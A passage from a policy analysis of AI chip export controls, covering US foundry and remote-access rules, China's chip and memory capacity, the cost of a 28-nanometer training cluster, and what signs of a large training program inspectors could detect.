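Relying on foundries and packagers to confirm transistor counts left another gap. A designer in China or with a Chinese parent could not become approved, but it could still order a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors and have the foundry confirm the count. In June 2026 two US senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (The Star, *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*, 2026).

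The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, leaves designers in countries that need a license for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Confirmations from foundries and packagers no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can now overcome the presumption only if they have approved or authorized status. Companies with a Chinese parent can't get either status under the January 2025 terms, so they need a license. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in South Korea's Electronic Times, explains the change.

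This closes the gap, but the presumption covers every logic chip at 16/14 nanometers or finer, including many for phones, cars and network equipment. A small Singaporean company with a harmless design now has to get approval or apply for a license before a foundry can deliver its chips. 이 writes that small design companies had been the main users of the old confirmations, and expects the change to hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packagers.

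The same rule sets the limit of 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, for renting computing power to Chinese companies without a license. US controls had not previously stopped foreign data centers from selling remote access to Chinese customers, a position the government took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of the European threshold.

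As Morrison Foerster explains, the limit applies to linked data centers combined, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. It also covers existing chips if their owner later rents them to such customers. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

### A state with its own factories

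Foundry checks do little against a state that designs, makes and uses chips at home. SMIC has made 7-nanometer chips for Huawei since at least 2023 without EUV machines, which the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell to China. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a chip in a Huawei phone was made with a finer SMIC process, though one still well short of TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Reuters reported that month that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. According to the report, people involved considered 2030 a realistic date for it to do so.

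SMIC's sales rose 20% in a single quarter to more than $3 billion, but this is weak evidence about its production of AI processors. 蘇 attributes the growth to stockpiling by computer makers, supporting chips for AI servers and higher demand for flash memory. The chips involved can all be made with older processes.

In 2025, Huawei produced about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and part of that came from the TSMC dies. As Huawei uses up those dies, it depends more on SMIC.

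Memory may be the tighter limit. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before then, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. It expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 of these processors, or about 190,000 H100-equivalents. The forecast may have been too low, because Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use HBM it had developed itself.

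The results are visible in the size of data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

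Factory controls have kept China behind in total AI computing capacity, which strongly affects how many large models its companies can train and run. But China still has enough capacity for an individual large training run. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, and CXMT's memory alone was expected to support six times that capacity in 2026. Huawei has already trained a model above the European threshold on Ascend chips.

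This is the strongest case against relying on factory controls, but specialization plays a small part in it. The problem is that China has not agreed to let anyone count the operations its chips perform.

### What a 28-nanometer chip would cost

Chip designers could also avoid advanced foundries by using an older process. Many companies run 28-nanometer production lines, which the US foundry rule doesn't cover because it applies only to 16/14 nanometers and below. How well could such chips train a large model?

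Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometer chip, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on at most 331 square millimeters. A 16-bit multiplier takes about four times as much circuitry, so a chip of the same size would perform about 23 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A 28-nanometer chip as large as the H100 could therefore reach about 57 trillion, and it would take 17 or 18 of them to match one H100.

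The neural-network chip that Xie and colleagues modeled, also a 28-nanometer design, is a useful guide to power use. It would have drawn about six times as much power as an H100 for the same throughput. The table applies both estimates to a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, assuming the chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

| | H100 | Custom 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32,000 | 560,000 |
| Power | 40 MW | 245 MW |
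| Tokens per chip in each training step | 500 | 29 |

The silicon for the whole cluster would cost less than $40 million, based on CSET's 2020 price of about $2,900 for a 28-nanometer wafer. About 63 chips of this size fit on a wafer, so if 70% of them worked, the cluster would take around 13,000 wafers. A large factory can process that many in less than a month. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the run would cost about as much as the silicon.

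The main problem is connecting the chips. The last row of the table assumes batches of 16 million tokens, which is only 29 tokens per chip. Each chip would have little arithmetic to do between exchanges of data, so it would spend much of its time waiting for data from the others. If the chips reached 10% of their peak speed instead of 40%, the run would need more than two million of them and might draw close to a gigawatt. The memory, circuit boards and network equipment for all of them would cost far more than the silicon.

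A rich state could still attempt this, which helps explain why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes 28-nanometer chips in its definition of advanced chips. Including older chips would bring in many more factories for less and less benefit. Each older generation fits roughly half as many transistors into the same area, so at 65 nanometers, two generations earlier, even the optimistic estimate rises to more than two million chips. The 28-nanometer line is also easy for inspectors to apply, because it is the last major generation with flat (planar) transistors.

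Limits on single chips wouldn't help because the imagined chip has a TPP of about 900, far below any US limit. A cluster limit based on total speed would work much better. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is equivalent to about 280 of these chips.

### What inspectors could see

A custom-chip program large enough for a run of 10^26 operations would leave different traces depending on the chip's design. The first column below assumes a chip twice as efficient as an H100, about the most that seems plausible for training. The second assumes a chip that keeps everything in on-chip memory, as Groq's does.

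| Sign | Custom chip with HBM | Chip without HBM | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order at an advanced foundry | Yes | Usually | No |
| HBM purchases | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Power for a 90-day run | 20 MW | Tens of megawatts | 245 MW or more |

Foundry orders are the best sign of the first two kinds of chip, because their volume alone attracts attention and a foundry can report them without knowing what the chip is for. HBM orders are a good second sign, because few products other than AI processors use much HBM and only a handful of companies make it. Monitoring only advanced foundries would miss 28-nanometer designs, but these need so much power that the data center should be conspicuous.

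Twenty megawatts, by contrast, is ordinary for a data center. An inspector outside the building couldn't tell a training cluster from one that hosts websites. If the owner had designed the chips and sold none, customs and sales records wouldn't help either, so the foundry's records would be almost the only evidence.

A chip's purpose is harder to establish than its existence. The Sophgo case suggests that even a foundry may not know who will use a chip, or what they will use it for. Inspectors who found a large order would still have to question the designer, test samples and visit the data center.

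Foreign governments get no foundry reports on chips made and used inside China. They can watch for new factories and data centers, and ask ASML and other suppliers which chipmaking machines they have sold. These machines deserve closer control than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can keep producing chips for decades. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger suggests that outsiders can measure the largest sites reasonably well, but a 20-megawatt site would be much easier to overlook.

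The easiest improvement would be for the US government to require that quarterly foundry reports also cover approved designers and very large orders of 28-nanometer logic chips, because the foundries already have these figures. Companies would object to revealing their production volumes, which are valuable secrets, so the government would have to keep the reports confidential.
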